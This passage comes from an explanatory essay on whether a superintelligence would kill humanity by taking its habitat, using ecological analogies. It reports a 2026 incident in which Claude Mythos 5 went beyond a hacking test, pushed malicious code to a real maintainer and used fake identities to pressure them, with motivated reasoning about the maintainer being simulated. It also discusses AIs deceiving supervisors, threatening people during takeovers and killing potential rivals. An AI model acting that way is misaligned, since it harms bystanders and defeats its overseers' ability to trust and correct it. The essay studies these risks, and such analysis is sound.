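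Thompson's argument works only if people are worth more to an AI than the resources they use. Yudkowsky concedes that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, a country that makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour still saves an hour's work by trading with it. But this assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that people would produce more with their land and sunlight than an AI could. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the price of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Soares observes that many of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. People would probably be in the same position with a superintelligence that had good robots, so trade is unlikely to protect them for long unless they have something the AI cannot make for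 itself.

### A little care and a little share

A harder objection to Christiano is that an AI could care slightly about people without devoting even a slight share of its resources to them. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and still choose extra stars over people whenever it couldn't have both.

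To illustrate how a little caring might save people, one commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that counts killing a person as a loss of 1 and gaining a star as worth 1,000. To this AI, eight billion deaths would be as bad as losing eight million stars. But a year's delay loses 360 billion stars, so the AI would delay for only about 12 minutes to spare people.

Greenblatt describes a different kind of caring, in which an AI sets aside some fraction of what it has, however much that grows. He expects that if people found aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet and not have it turned into computers, people would leave them alone, even though the planet could be put to better use. He thinks it reasonably plausible that an AI would respect existing beings in a similar way. Such an AI would not give human survival less weight as more stars came within its reach.

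"Slight caring" can therefore mean a w of a billionth or one a million times smaller. Christiano and Greenblatt are right that a billionth would be enough for a patient AI without close rivals to spare people, and their critics are right that the smaller value would not. Which is more likely depends on where an AI's concern for people comes from, so we can't infer it from how few resources sparing them would take.

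An AI that liked having people around might also preserve them in a way they would not want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that even keen conservationists might edit malaria-spreading mosquitoes or flesh-eating parasites out of nature if they could. Such an AI might want to edit people too, or might keep them forever in a world based on the values of the 2020s. Greenblatt thinks that an AI motivated to help people would quite naturally ask what they wanted, and that doing so would take few extra resources. If he is wrong, an AI could use all the resources needed to spare people and still produce something most people would consider as bad as death.

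### What people pay to spare other species

People do care somewhat about other species, so their treatment of those species is a rough test of what partial concern achieves. In one case, efforts to protect a fish the length of a finger delayed a federal dam.

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2022) says the dam would not generate electricity and that the agency wanted a lake to attract tourists. Biologists then discovered the snail darter in the river. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, when its only known home was the stretch of river that the dam would flood, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removal of the Snail Darter From the Federal List* (2022).

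Conservationists, farmers and the Cherokee went to court, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in favor of protecting the fish. The justices read the Endangered Species Act as a command to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost", which corresponds to an enormous w. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Snail Darter Swims Off Endangered List* reports that the ruling halted the dam for two years.

Sparing the fish's river would probably have saved money overall. Congress had set up a committee that could exempt projects from the Act, and in January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico because the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. Congress exempted the dam anyway, as the Columbia Basin Bulletin recounts, and the valley was flooded by the end of the year. The decision made little sense for the country, but it suited the dam's supporters, who had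 more influence over that vote than the people who cared about the fish.

The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers, and people later found previously unknown populations. The government reclassified the fish from endangered to threatened in 1984, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Service Proposes Removing Storied Snail Darter from Endangered Species Act* (2021), and took it off the list in 2022. Some biologists now argue that it was never a separate species. People destroyed the only habitat they knew it had and kept the fish, much as a nearly indifferent AI might destroy the Earth and keep people in shelters. The transplants took effort, and the court case gave biologists time for them, but the fish was also lucky to have undiscovered populations, which humanity does not have.

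People spend generously on other species by Christiano's standard. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on many causes, including the environment. US federal and state agencies alone spent about $1.2 billion on threatened and endangered species in 2020, according to an Associated Press analysis, which is more than 50 millionths of the American economy. But about half of the money went to salmon and steelhead trout, and the Virginia fringed mountain snail received the least, $100.

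The money also falls well short of what the threatened species need. *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy et al., 2012) estimated that moving every threatened bird species at least one step down the Red List's scale of risk would cost $0.9–1.2 billion a year. That is roughly a million dollars a year per species, or about one part in 75 million of the world economy at the time. Governments and charities were paying about 12% of the total. Protecting the most important sites for wildlife on land would cost about $76 billion a year, or a tenth of 1% of the world economy.

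Lack of money for conservation matters because conservation usually helps. *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies that compared what happened with and without measures such as removing invasive species or protecting land. In about two thirds of the comparisons, the measures improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. People therefore leave many species at risk even though they know how to help them, could easily afford it and mostly wish them well.

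This is evidence against assuming that an AI would spare people just because doing so would take a small share of its resources. Most people would probably say that a bird species is worth a 75-millionth of the world economy, but nobody makes that choice for the whole world. The people who care about the bird have to persuade people who are thinking about something else, and meanwhile its forest is still being cleared. A society of many AIs with different owners and goals could fail people in the same way. A single AI with a small but genuine concern for people would have less of this problem, because it could make the choice alone.

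People would also be easier to remember than the mountain snail, and in that respect they are more like the salmon. There is one human species, and an AI would have to deal with it from the start, whereas conservationists divide their attention among tens of thousands of threatened species. A patient AI would lose about one part in 66 billion from a month's delay, roughly a thousandth of the share of the world economy needed to save one threatened bird. Humanity's failure to save every bird is therefore weak evidence that an AI with the same level of concern would let people die.

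However, an AI would have less time to act. Conservationists had two years to move the snail darter because a court stopped the dam, and the Chinese paddlefish died out because serious help came decades too late. An AI whose industry doubled every month would have to build the shelters before the heat or hunger arrived. If it waited a year, its industry would be about 4,000 times as large.

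## Whether AI trained by people would be indifferent to them

Thylacines had no influence over what Tasmanian farmers cared about, because people's concern for other species grew out of human evolution and culture. People who build an AI are in a better position, because they choose what it learns from, reward it for behaving as they want and can discard a version they don't like. The orthogonality thesis implies that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not that this kind of training would be likely to produce one.

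### How training might produce concern

Companies first train a large language model to predict text, most of it written by people. To predict the next line of a novel or a letter of complaint, the model has to learn a lot about what people want and what hurts them. Companies then reward the model for answers that people, or other models, rate as helpful and harmless. They also train it on tasks that a computer can grade, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests.

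Unlike an engineer, who can build a dam without ever thinking about ants, a language model can't get through this training without learning about people, so complete indifference would seem odd. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that there are many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He expects preferences to form messily and doubts that most minds end up with simple, consistent ones. He could see the chance that an AI cares a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

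In support, Christiano points out that people spend resources on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Concern for animals may be a similar by-product, with the sympathy people feel for a child in pain extending to dogs and whales but hardly at all to snails. But these examples all come from human minds, which, unlike language models, evolved in families and small groups.

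A model can know a lot about people without caring about them. If it can predict how a widow writes about her grief, it can also predict what a con man would write to her. Any concern for people would have to come mainly from the rewards used in training, which largely depend on satisfying whoever set the task. The people in the habitat argument are bystanders who happen to live where the AI would build. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, so bystanders count for something, but a model could learn to serve its user very well and learn much less about sparing strangers.

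Being noticed can also be dangerous. Unlike *Partula* snails, thylacines had a bounty on them, because farmers wanted them gone. Christiano argues that AIs would probably care about people "one way or the other", and might not like them very much. An AI could also want people to be more predictable, or to stop interrupting it. He thinks preferences like these are more likely to cause human extinction than complete indifference, where an AI kills people incidentally for resources.

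### Whether a little concern is easier to instil than a lot

Soares thinks slight concern for people is almost as hard to instil in an AI as full alignment, even though a small amount of something is usually easier to produce than a large amount. He means concern that would survive the AI's reflection on its own aims. For his reasons, he refers readers to the orthogonality thesis and to the "fragility of value", the idea that a goal can include nearly everything people value and still lead to a worthless future because of what it omits.

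The argument is probably that the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about, rather than how much. An engineer who wants an AI to give people's welfare a weight of one billionth still has to give it an accurate idea of people and their welfare, and the small weight doesn't make that any easier.

This is a good argument about concern that engineers try to instil on purpose. But Christiano relies partly on concern that arises by accident, and such concern might not need to be accurate. Someone who knows nothing about bats can still leave a roost alone. Keeping people alive is a much simpler aim than giving them good lives, so a crude preference might be enough to protect them.

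Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he would not count people as spared if the AI satisfied that preference by building an improved imitation of them. So he and Christiano agree that some preference related to people could well survive training. They disagree more about whether living people would be the best way to satisfy it.

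### Caring about something that resembles people

Suppose training makes an AI like grateful messages, because models that earned them got higher ratings. While the AI has few options, the best way to get these messages is to help people, so it looks like a devoted assistant. Once it can build whatever it wants, it could produce thousands of them a second with a computer running on 100 watts, the power that one human body uses. The AI's preference would not have changed, but helping people would no longer be the best way to satisfy it.

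A commenter on Soares's post argues that an AI's preference for "something about humans" may coincide with keeping them alive and well at low levels of intelligence but not at very high ones. Soares illustrated this in a 2023 parable, which appears in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky. In the parable, an AI burns everyone for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" act out whatever its training taught it to like. Soares makes the puppets' speech endlessly varied because he is also answering people who are reassured by the idea that an AI's values would be complex. The parable illustrates the worry but is not evidence of how likely it is.

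People did something similar with the aurochs. They liked its meat and milk but not its temper, so they bred cattle that suited them better and hunted the wild animals. The aurochs is now extinct, and there are well over a billion cattle.

Caring can also be directed at particular individuals. Parents would not exchange their child for a politer one, because they love that child and not a set of qualities that another child might have more of. An AI attached to existing people in the same way would not want puppets in their place. Human writing is full of such attachments, so a model might learn them. But no one can tell from customer ratings whether a model cares about the customer or the rating, because it would give the same helpful answer either way.

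### How models treated strangers in 2026

There is now some evidence about how AI systems behave when a stranger's interests get in the way of a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

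Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

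During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if he or she were part of the simulation. If the model really believed this, the attack would reveal little about its concern for people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary it was using as a record of its work. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, this time with a simulator supplying the responses so that it could not harm anyone. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

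With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

So information about the person changed only what the model said about the attack, and it took an instruction to change what the model did. This suggests that training had taught Mythos 5 to follow instructions better than it had taught it to care about strangers. Facts did change its actions in another case, though. In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of separate incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. When Anthropic replayed that incident with altered evidence, the model stopped, but only once the evidence that it was on the real internet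 was unambiguous.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. Another was that the date was 2026, although the model had been in use only since June 2026. In some answers, Mythos 5 justified the attack by reasoning that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one.

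The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to check.

Other models behaved similarly. Of seven tested in the replayed incident, six often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. In many attacks, the model's written reasoning didn't mention harm to real people or systems. It did so in 11–57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

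Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model refrained, they looked at the reasons it gave.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
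| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it didn't expect an attack to work. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might attack. The Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

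The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

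In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence that training helped. But in Anthropic's own simulation of the earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 attempted an attack in only 1% of AISI's exercises, so a model's apparent regard for strangers can depend heavily on the details of the test.

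All these results come from hacking exercises, where the model's job is to break into computer systems, and much of the analysis relies on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. The results can't establish how a model would treat people while running a farm or a power company.

Good conduct learned in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training might generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which could explain why its answers were better than its conduct. An AI running most of the world's industry, with nobody able to correct it, would be in a situation much less like its training than any of these tests were.

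### Three failures that look alike

Mythos 5 may have had no concern for people, some concern that failed to affect its actions, or concern for something that only resembled people's welfare. Which of these was true would make no difference to the maintainer, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the model.

An AI with no concern for people might know that an attack would hurt someone, and say so when asked, but that knowledge would give it no reason to stop. Giving it better information wouldn't help, and its makers would have to rely on orders and restrictions on what it could do until they found a way to make it care.

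An AI's concern for people might fail to guide its actions because the AI cares more about finishing a task, talks itself out of the concern, or doesn't think of it at the right moment. Its makers could then build on that concern, since training might strengthen the link between what the AI judges to be harmful and what it does.

An AI that cares about the wrong thing is the hardest to detect, because it could behave well until it had the power to replace people with something it liked better. The hacking tests could not reveal this, since they gave the models no such power.

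Mythos 5's excuses are some evidence that it had a concern that it didn't act on. A driver who doesn't care about speed limits has no need to convince himself that he is on a private road. But the model may have learned only to make its reasoning sound acceptable. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that analyses of the model's internal workings indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. This evidence doesn't rule out indifference to strangers, because a model could be aware that it was breaking a rule without caring about the person the rule protects.

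When people destroy habitats, they most often seem to have some concern for the species there, but it doesn't guide what they do. Most people would say they don't want a species to die out, and China put the paddlefish on its protected list while a dam still blocked the fish from its spawning grounds. Some losses fit the other descriptions better. Hardly anyone thought about most of the lost snails, and the aurochs was displaced by an animal that people preferred.

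The comparison with Mythos 5 is imperfect, because the people who care about a species are often not the ones clearing its forest, whereas the same model gave the right answer in conversation and did the wrong thing when carrying out tasks. But in both cases, a sincere-sounding answer about the value of others is a poor guide to how they will be treated when they are in the way. The third premise of the habitat argument therefore doesn't require strict indifference, since an AI could say that people should survive and still build over humanity's last farmland.

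## Whether rivalry is needed after all

Two herds of deer that graze the same hillside at different hours may never meet, but each leaves less grass for the other. Ecologists call this exploitative competition, in which animals or plants harm each other only by using up something they both need. *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition* explains that in interference competition, one acts directly against the other, for example by attacking it or releasing toxic chemicals.

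Interference resembles rivalry more closely than exploitation does, although a bacterium that poisons its neighbours does not know it is competing. Exploitation requires no hostility or contest, so an indifferent AI could do it, but only if the two sides need some of the same things.

Competition has caused few known extinctions. Peh and Bird note that biologists record far fewer extinctions from competition than from predation, though competition may only be slower. Nearly 20% of North America's vascular plants are naturalised foreign species, yet there is little or no evidence that they have driven any native species extinct. In Hawaii, 40 foreign species of freshwater fish had settled by 2008 and all five native species had survived, according to The New York Times (2008). The biologist James Brown and his colleagues argued that newcomers can push native species out of much of their habitat,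 but that the natives survive in refuges where they compete better. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss or interactions such as predation.

One reason is that exploitation tends to limit itself. A newcomer that eats most of the grass goes hungry too, and its numbers stop growing. Habitat conversion has no such limit, because a car park doesn't shrink when the beetles beneath it die. Conversion can also destroy the refuges where a species might otherwise survive.

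Conversion doesn't require the two sides to need the same things, only the same place. The engineers at Gezhouba wanted electricity from a river that the paddlefish needed to swim up. Animals can also do this to each other. *The impacts of biological invasions* describes how waste from the slipper limpet, a sea snail, turns sandy seabed into mud with little oxygen. Animals that need clean sand lose their home, even if they eat nothing the limpet eats. The habitat argument for AI risk therefore has a stronger basis than ordinary competition.

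### A competitor without the usual limits

Even ordinary competition could cause extinctions if the newcomer escaped the trade-offs that normally limit species. In Tilman's model, the best competitors spread slowly, which leaves room for weaker species. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, examined what happens when people remove that handicap by planting a foreign species repeatedly or importing it without its diseases. They cite a study of 473 European plant species now growing wild in the United States, which found that on average 84% fewer fungi infected each species there than in Europe.

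Their simulation began with 20 species living together. They then gave the tenth-best competitor a constant supply of seeds from outside. As they increased the supply, that species drove three, then five, then seven of the ten weaker competitors extinct. It did not affect the nine stronger ones.

Their equations imply a simple rule for two species whose local populations die out at the same rate. If the stronger competitor holds a share q of all patches, the weaker one survives only if

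e/c < (1 − q)²

where e and c are the weaker species' rates of local extinction and colonisation, as in Levins's model. A weed with an e/c of 0.1 dies out once the competitor holds about 68% of the patches. If people simply destroyed patches, they would have to destroy 90% to have the same effect. The competitor does more damage per patch because it keeps moving into patches where the weed still lives.

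AI could be a competitor of this kind. Factories could keep sending machines to places the machines could never have spread to by themselves, much as nurseries supply garden plants, and no living disease would infect them. But people are much harder to displace than weeds. If people's e/c were one ten-thousandth, the machines would have to hold 99% of all patches to displace them. Catford and colleagues also stress that most introduced species never become dominant, so their result shows only what an unusual newcomer could do.

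### Shared and unshared needs

People and AI systems both use land, energy, fresh water and metals, and they could come into conflict over these even if their aims were compatible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but the two are probably at odds if there might not be enough energy to finish both projects.

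People need food, breathable air and mild temperatures, and an AI would not. It would have no reason to take them, but that does not make them safe, because it would also have no reason to look after them. An AI that cools its computers with river water, for example, has some interest in keeping the river cool but none in keeping the soil fertile.

*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* suggests that some things people need, such as clean air, water and a stable climate, might interfere with an AI's optimal functioning. For instance, oxygen and moisture corrode metal. But an AI could prevent this corrosion much more easily by sealing its buildings than by changing the whole atmosphere, so this is a weak reason to expect extinction. Heat that an AI can tolerate but people can't is a bigger worry.

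*Resource competition and technological diversity* argues that the kind of competition depends on whether the resource can be divided. Species can share a divisible resource by using it at different times or in different places, but they fight directly over an indivisible one. Land and electricity are divisible, but the Earth's average temperature isn't, because people can't keep the planet at 15°C while an AI keeps it at 50°C. If people objected to the heat, neither side could resolve the conflict by taking a smaller share, although they could agree on a limit.

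A superintelligence could harm people even if it were so different from us that it eventually used other resources or lived somewhere else, as some people expect. That difference would protect people if it held from the start, since an AI that did all its building in the asteroid belt would leave their farms alone. But a superintelligence's first factories would have to be on Earth, and a new source of energy would still release heat there. Ants similarly lose their nests when people build refineries, even though ants don't need oil.

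### When being ignored is safe

Optimists sometimes argue from biology that powerful creatures with different aims rarely wipe each other out, and usually help, avoid or ignore each other. Farmers protect bees because bees pollinate their crops, swimmers avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to cooperate or keep away as well as to kill, so these optimists see no reason to expect a superintelligence to behave differently.

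This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a stronger species always attacks a weaker one. It works less well against the habitat argument, because it relies on the assumption that indifference is safe. That depends on what the indifferent party is doing, and where. An AI that only played Go on a few computers could ignore people forever without hurting them, but an equally indifferent AI that covered the continents with factories could kill them.

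Another problem with the argument is that greater ability usually means acting on a larger scale. A fishing village can ignore plankton without harming them, but eight billion people burning coal and oil make the sea more acidic, which makes it harder for some plankton to build their shells. Most of those people have never thought about plankton. Avoiding such harm also takes some effort, and an indifferent AI would make that effort only if it gained something by it.

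Examples of peaceful coexistence are easier to find than examples of extinction, because extinct species are no longer here to count. Most pairs of species also hardly affect each other, so a tally of all pairs is weak evidence of what happens when one species starts to rebuild the whole planet.

Bees are safe with farmers as long as farmers have no cheaper way to pollinate their crops. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when AI stops needing people. AI systems in the model divide their activity between helping people and copying themselves. Now and then a failure hits many copies at once, and people help restore them. None of the AI systems has the goal of killing people, but Lo and Zhao assume that self-copying does people some harm, and that AI's influence on people grows as it becomes more abundant.

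If AI can outgrow people without their help, people survive in the long run only if the share of its activity that helps them is above

(b − g/L) / (a + b)

where a measures the benefit from helpful activity, b the harm from self-copying, g how fast the human population would grow without AI, and L the upper limit on AI's influence. If L is very large and the help is as strong as the harm, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful. Below the threshold, the human population eventually falls to zero.

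If AI systems can't recover from failures without people, however, the human population never falls to zero. As it shrinks, each failure cuts AI back further, which reduces the harm to people.

In one set of simulations, AI could partly restore itself and the threshold for its helpful share was 32%. The share started below that, and the outcome depended on chance. In one run, five early failures held AI back long enough for its helpful share to pass the threshold, and the human population kept growing. In another, there was only one early failure and people died out. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. These figures depend on the values that Lo and Zhao chose, so they aren't a forecast. The model also assumes the harm rather than explaining it. But it shows that once AI can maintain itself, a partnership can end in extinction without either side turning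 on the other.

### How conflict comes back in

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares first argues that an indifferent AI would kill people by taking energy. His second reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves might not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than watching them closely enough to stop them, or than making all its infrastructure safe from a future competitor.

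This is rivalry, because the AI would be disabling people as potential opponents. The argument is stronger for an AI that has only just become more powerful than people than for one with a huge industry. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests that guarding each person with several superintelligent guards would not take many more resources than keeping that person alive.

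A strictly indifferent AI would still choose whichever option used fewer resources, however small the difference. But an AI could stop people building a competitor by taking their chip factories and power plants. Survivors farming on a mountainside could not build a superintelligence, so an AI would have little reason to kill them as rivals. Habitat loss explains better than rivalry why nobody would be left, though rivalry explains why an AI might attack people who still have industries and armies.

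Christiano thinks complete indifference could lead an AI to kill people for resources, but he ranks three other causes of mass death above it. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely of these. If two evenly matched AIs both wait two days to spare people, they lose about a trillionth of the total. If only one waits while their industries are doubling every month, its share falls from 50% to about 49%. An AI with a slight concern for people might accept the first loss but refuse the second.

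Christiano suggests that fairly weak AIs might kill many people while seizing power. They might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might kill because they have no other reliable way to stop people from fighting back. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, but adds that an AI might spare some to keep human allies while it consolidated power.

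Christiano's third cause is unusual preferences. An AI might want the Earth in particular as a giant data centre, be too impatient to delay its expansion, or dislike people. Only the last of these is hostility. An AI that wanted the Earth for a data centre could be indifferent to the people living on it.

Greenblatt seems to reverse Christiano's order, since he considers industrial expansion the largest source of extinction risk. Part of the disagreement is about labels, because Greenblatt attributes deaths from an industrial race between AIs to expansion, whereas Christiano would attribute many of them to conflict. Soares disagrees with Christiano more directly. He doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the cause Christiano considers most likely becomes much less important, so the ranking depends heavily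 on how many powerful AIs there are.

AIs can be rivals of each other without being rivals of people. In 1991 the retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and the oil and smoke harmed birds that neither side had any quarrel with. Critch and Tsimerman imagine people being harmed in a similar way. In one of their stories, countries give fleets of drones fixed rules for responding to attacks. Each response triggers a stronger one, and the drones keep fighting while the people they were built to defend die out. Such a war could destroy people's habitat, much as a farm destroys a thylacine's.

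### Whether people would die quietly

Some critics find it hard to believe that people would let an AI destroy their habitat without a fight. If the oceans were about to boil, people would attack the factories and power plants responsible. They would either win while they still could or become such a nuisance that the AI exterminated them. For people to die purely as a side effect, they would have to lose nearly all their power before most of them realised what was happening.

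This is a strong objection to stories in which billions of people watch helplessly for decades, but it is weaker if AI industry grows very fast. An industry that doubled every month could go from today's energy use to 500 times as much in nine months, leaving people little time to organise.

The objection also assumes there is a clear moment to fight. Nobody attacks a solar farm built on a wheat field that their neighbour sold legally. By the time food runs short, the machines may own most of the land and control the police. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, the people who protest have already lost their economic and political power.

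Critch and Tsimerman classify mass deaths by the original intention. If someone sets out to kill one group and nearly everyone dies as a result, they count it as intentional. They classify their story about farmland as unintentional even though machines kill some protesters, because the machine economy was already starving people before the violence began. By that standard, extinction can still be a side effect even if it ends in a fight, because the AI would have had no reason to fight people if it had not first taken what they needed.

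This distinction is useful for prevention because training an AI not to hate people or want to dominate them would not stop a conflict that began with its need for land. The AI would also have to be willing to build less or build elsewhere.

### What is left if one story is wrong

An AI's use of resources can kill everyone even if that isn't the most likely cause of human extinction. A dam can drown an ant colony even if gardeners kill far more colonies with poison. If the four premises of the habitat argument are all true, people die whether or not an AI thinks of them as opponents. Christiano can accept this and still think conflict is more likely, because he doubts that an AI would give people no weight at all.

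Someone who thinks an AI would never see people as rivals can set aside Soares's worry about a second superintelligence and much of the danger from a violent takeover. The habitat argument still applies, and one common reason for rejecting rivalry strengthens it. If people would be too weak to threaten a superintelligence, they would probably also be too weak to stop it from building over their farms.

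Someone who thinks an AI would care slightly about people can answer the habitat argument well, as long as the AI is patient and has no close competitors. But they still have to worry about the causes that Christiano ranks higher. Suppose that sparing people made an AI's takeover one percentage point more likely to fail, and that a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. Sparing them would then reduce its expected gain by 1% of everything, which is ten million times the loss that an AI willing to give up only a billionth would accept. Christiano thinks AIs may well care slightly about people, yet he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

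## What people can do that displaced species could not

In July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $50 billion in bonds to finance a data centre. Residents submitted 425 signatures and forced a referendum (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The paddlefish had no way to contest the Gezhouba dam. The habitat argument's fourth premise, that people cannot stop an AI's projects, is false today. It would become true only if people lost the ability to stop them, or if AI industry grew too fast for people to use that ability.

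### Whether AI can do without people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that one species wipes out another in one of three ways. It competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes the other species, or alters the climate or surroundings until the other species can't survive. They say none of these applies to current AI.

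In their view, AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because it depends on people to supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks and to maintain it. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, since it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. They argue that it could not kill people on a large scale unless it gained control of weapons of mass destruction, and that governments decide whether to build weapons an AI could control. As for the climate, people choose how much AI infrastructure to build and how to power it.

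Each path to extinction therefore passes several "checkpoints" where people could see the danger and step in. Before an AI could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction and cable-laying, and people could intervene at every major step. A superintelligence might trick people into doing this building for it. Richards and colleagues would respond by tackling the manipulation that already happens, much as companies train staff to spot phishing emails. They concede that if machines ran the whole supply chain, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources and kill them, but they consider this too remote to rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

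They also dispute that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The example counts against the second-species argument but fits the habitat argument well, because the plants altered conditions across much of the world without intelligence or ill will.

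Critics of the essay replied that AI depends on people only for now. Companies and governments that hand more of their work to AI will tend to get ahead of those that don't, so they have a reason to pass each checkpoint, whether that takes 15 years or 150. A checkpoint also helps only if people recognise it. A superintelligence that still needed people could act like an employee who pretends to love the job for the salary, and its supervisors might not notice.

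An AI that depended on human labor might still not protect everyone. People can't live without plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests and driven many plant species extinct, because they don't need every kind. An AI might likewise need only a few million engineers, electricians and miners, and the farmers who fed them.

The essay's account of the physical economy is still accurate in late 2026. People build the data centres, mine the copper and repair the turbines, and no fleet of robots could take over the whole supply chain. Richards and colleagues also expected robotics to keep lagging behind AI, because software is much easier to copy and improve than machinery. That forecast is less certain now that AI does some of the research that improves AI. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according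 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). AI that can help with this research can probably help design robots too.

As long as people run the chip factories, power stations and repair crews, AI can't use resources on a vast scale without them. An AI that let everyone die before machines could do this work would soon lose its electricity, and then its chips as they wore out. This protection will end once machines can do the work, and companies have a commercial reason to automate every part of it.

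### When trade protects the weaker side

An AI that could manage without people might still prefer to trade with them. Sceptics often answer that "we don't trade with ants", but Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is mainly because we can't communicate with ants, even though they could do useful work for us.

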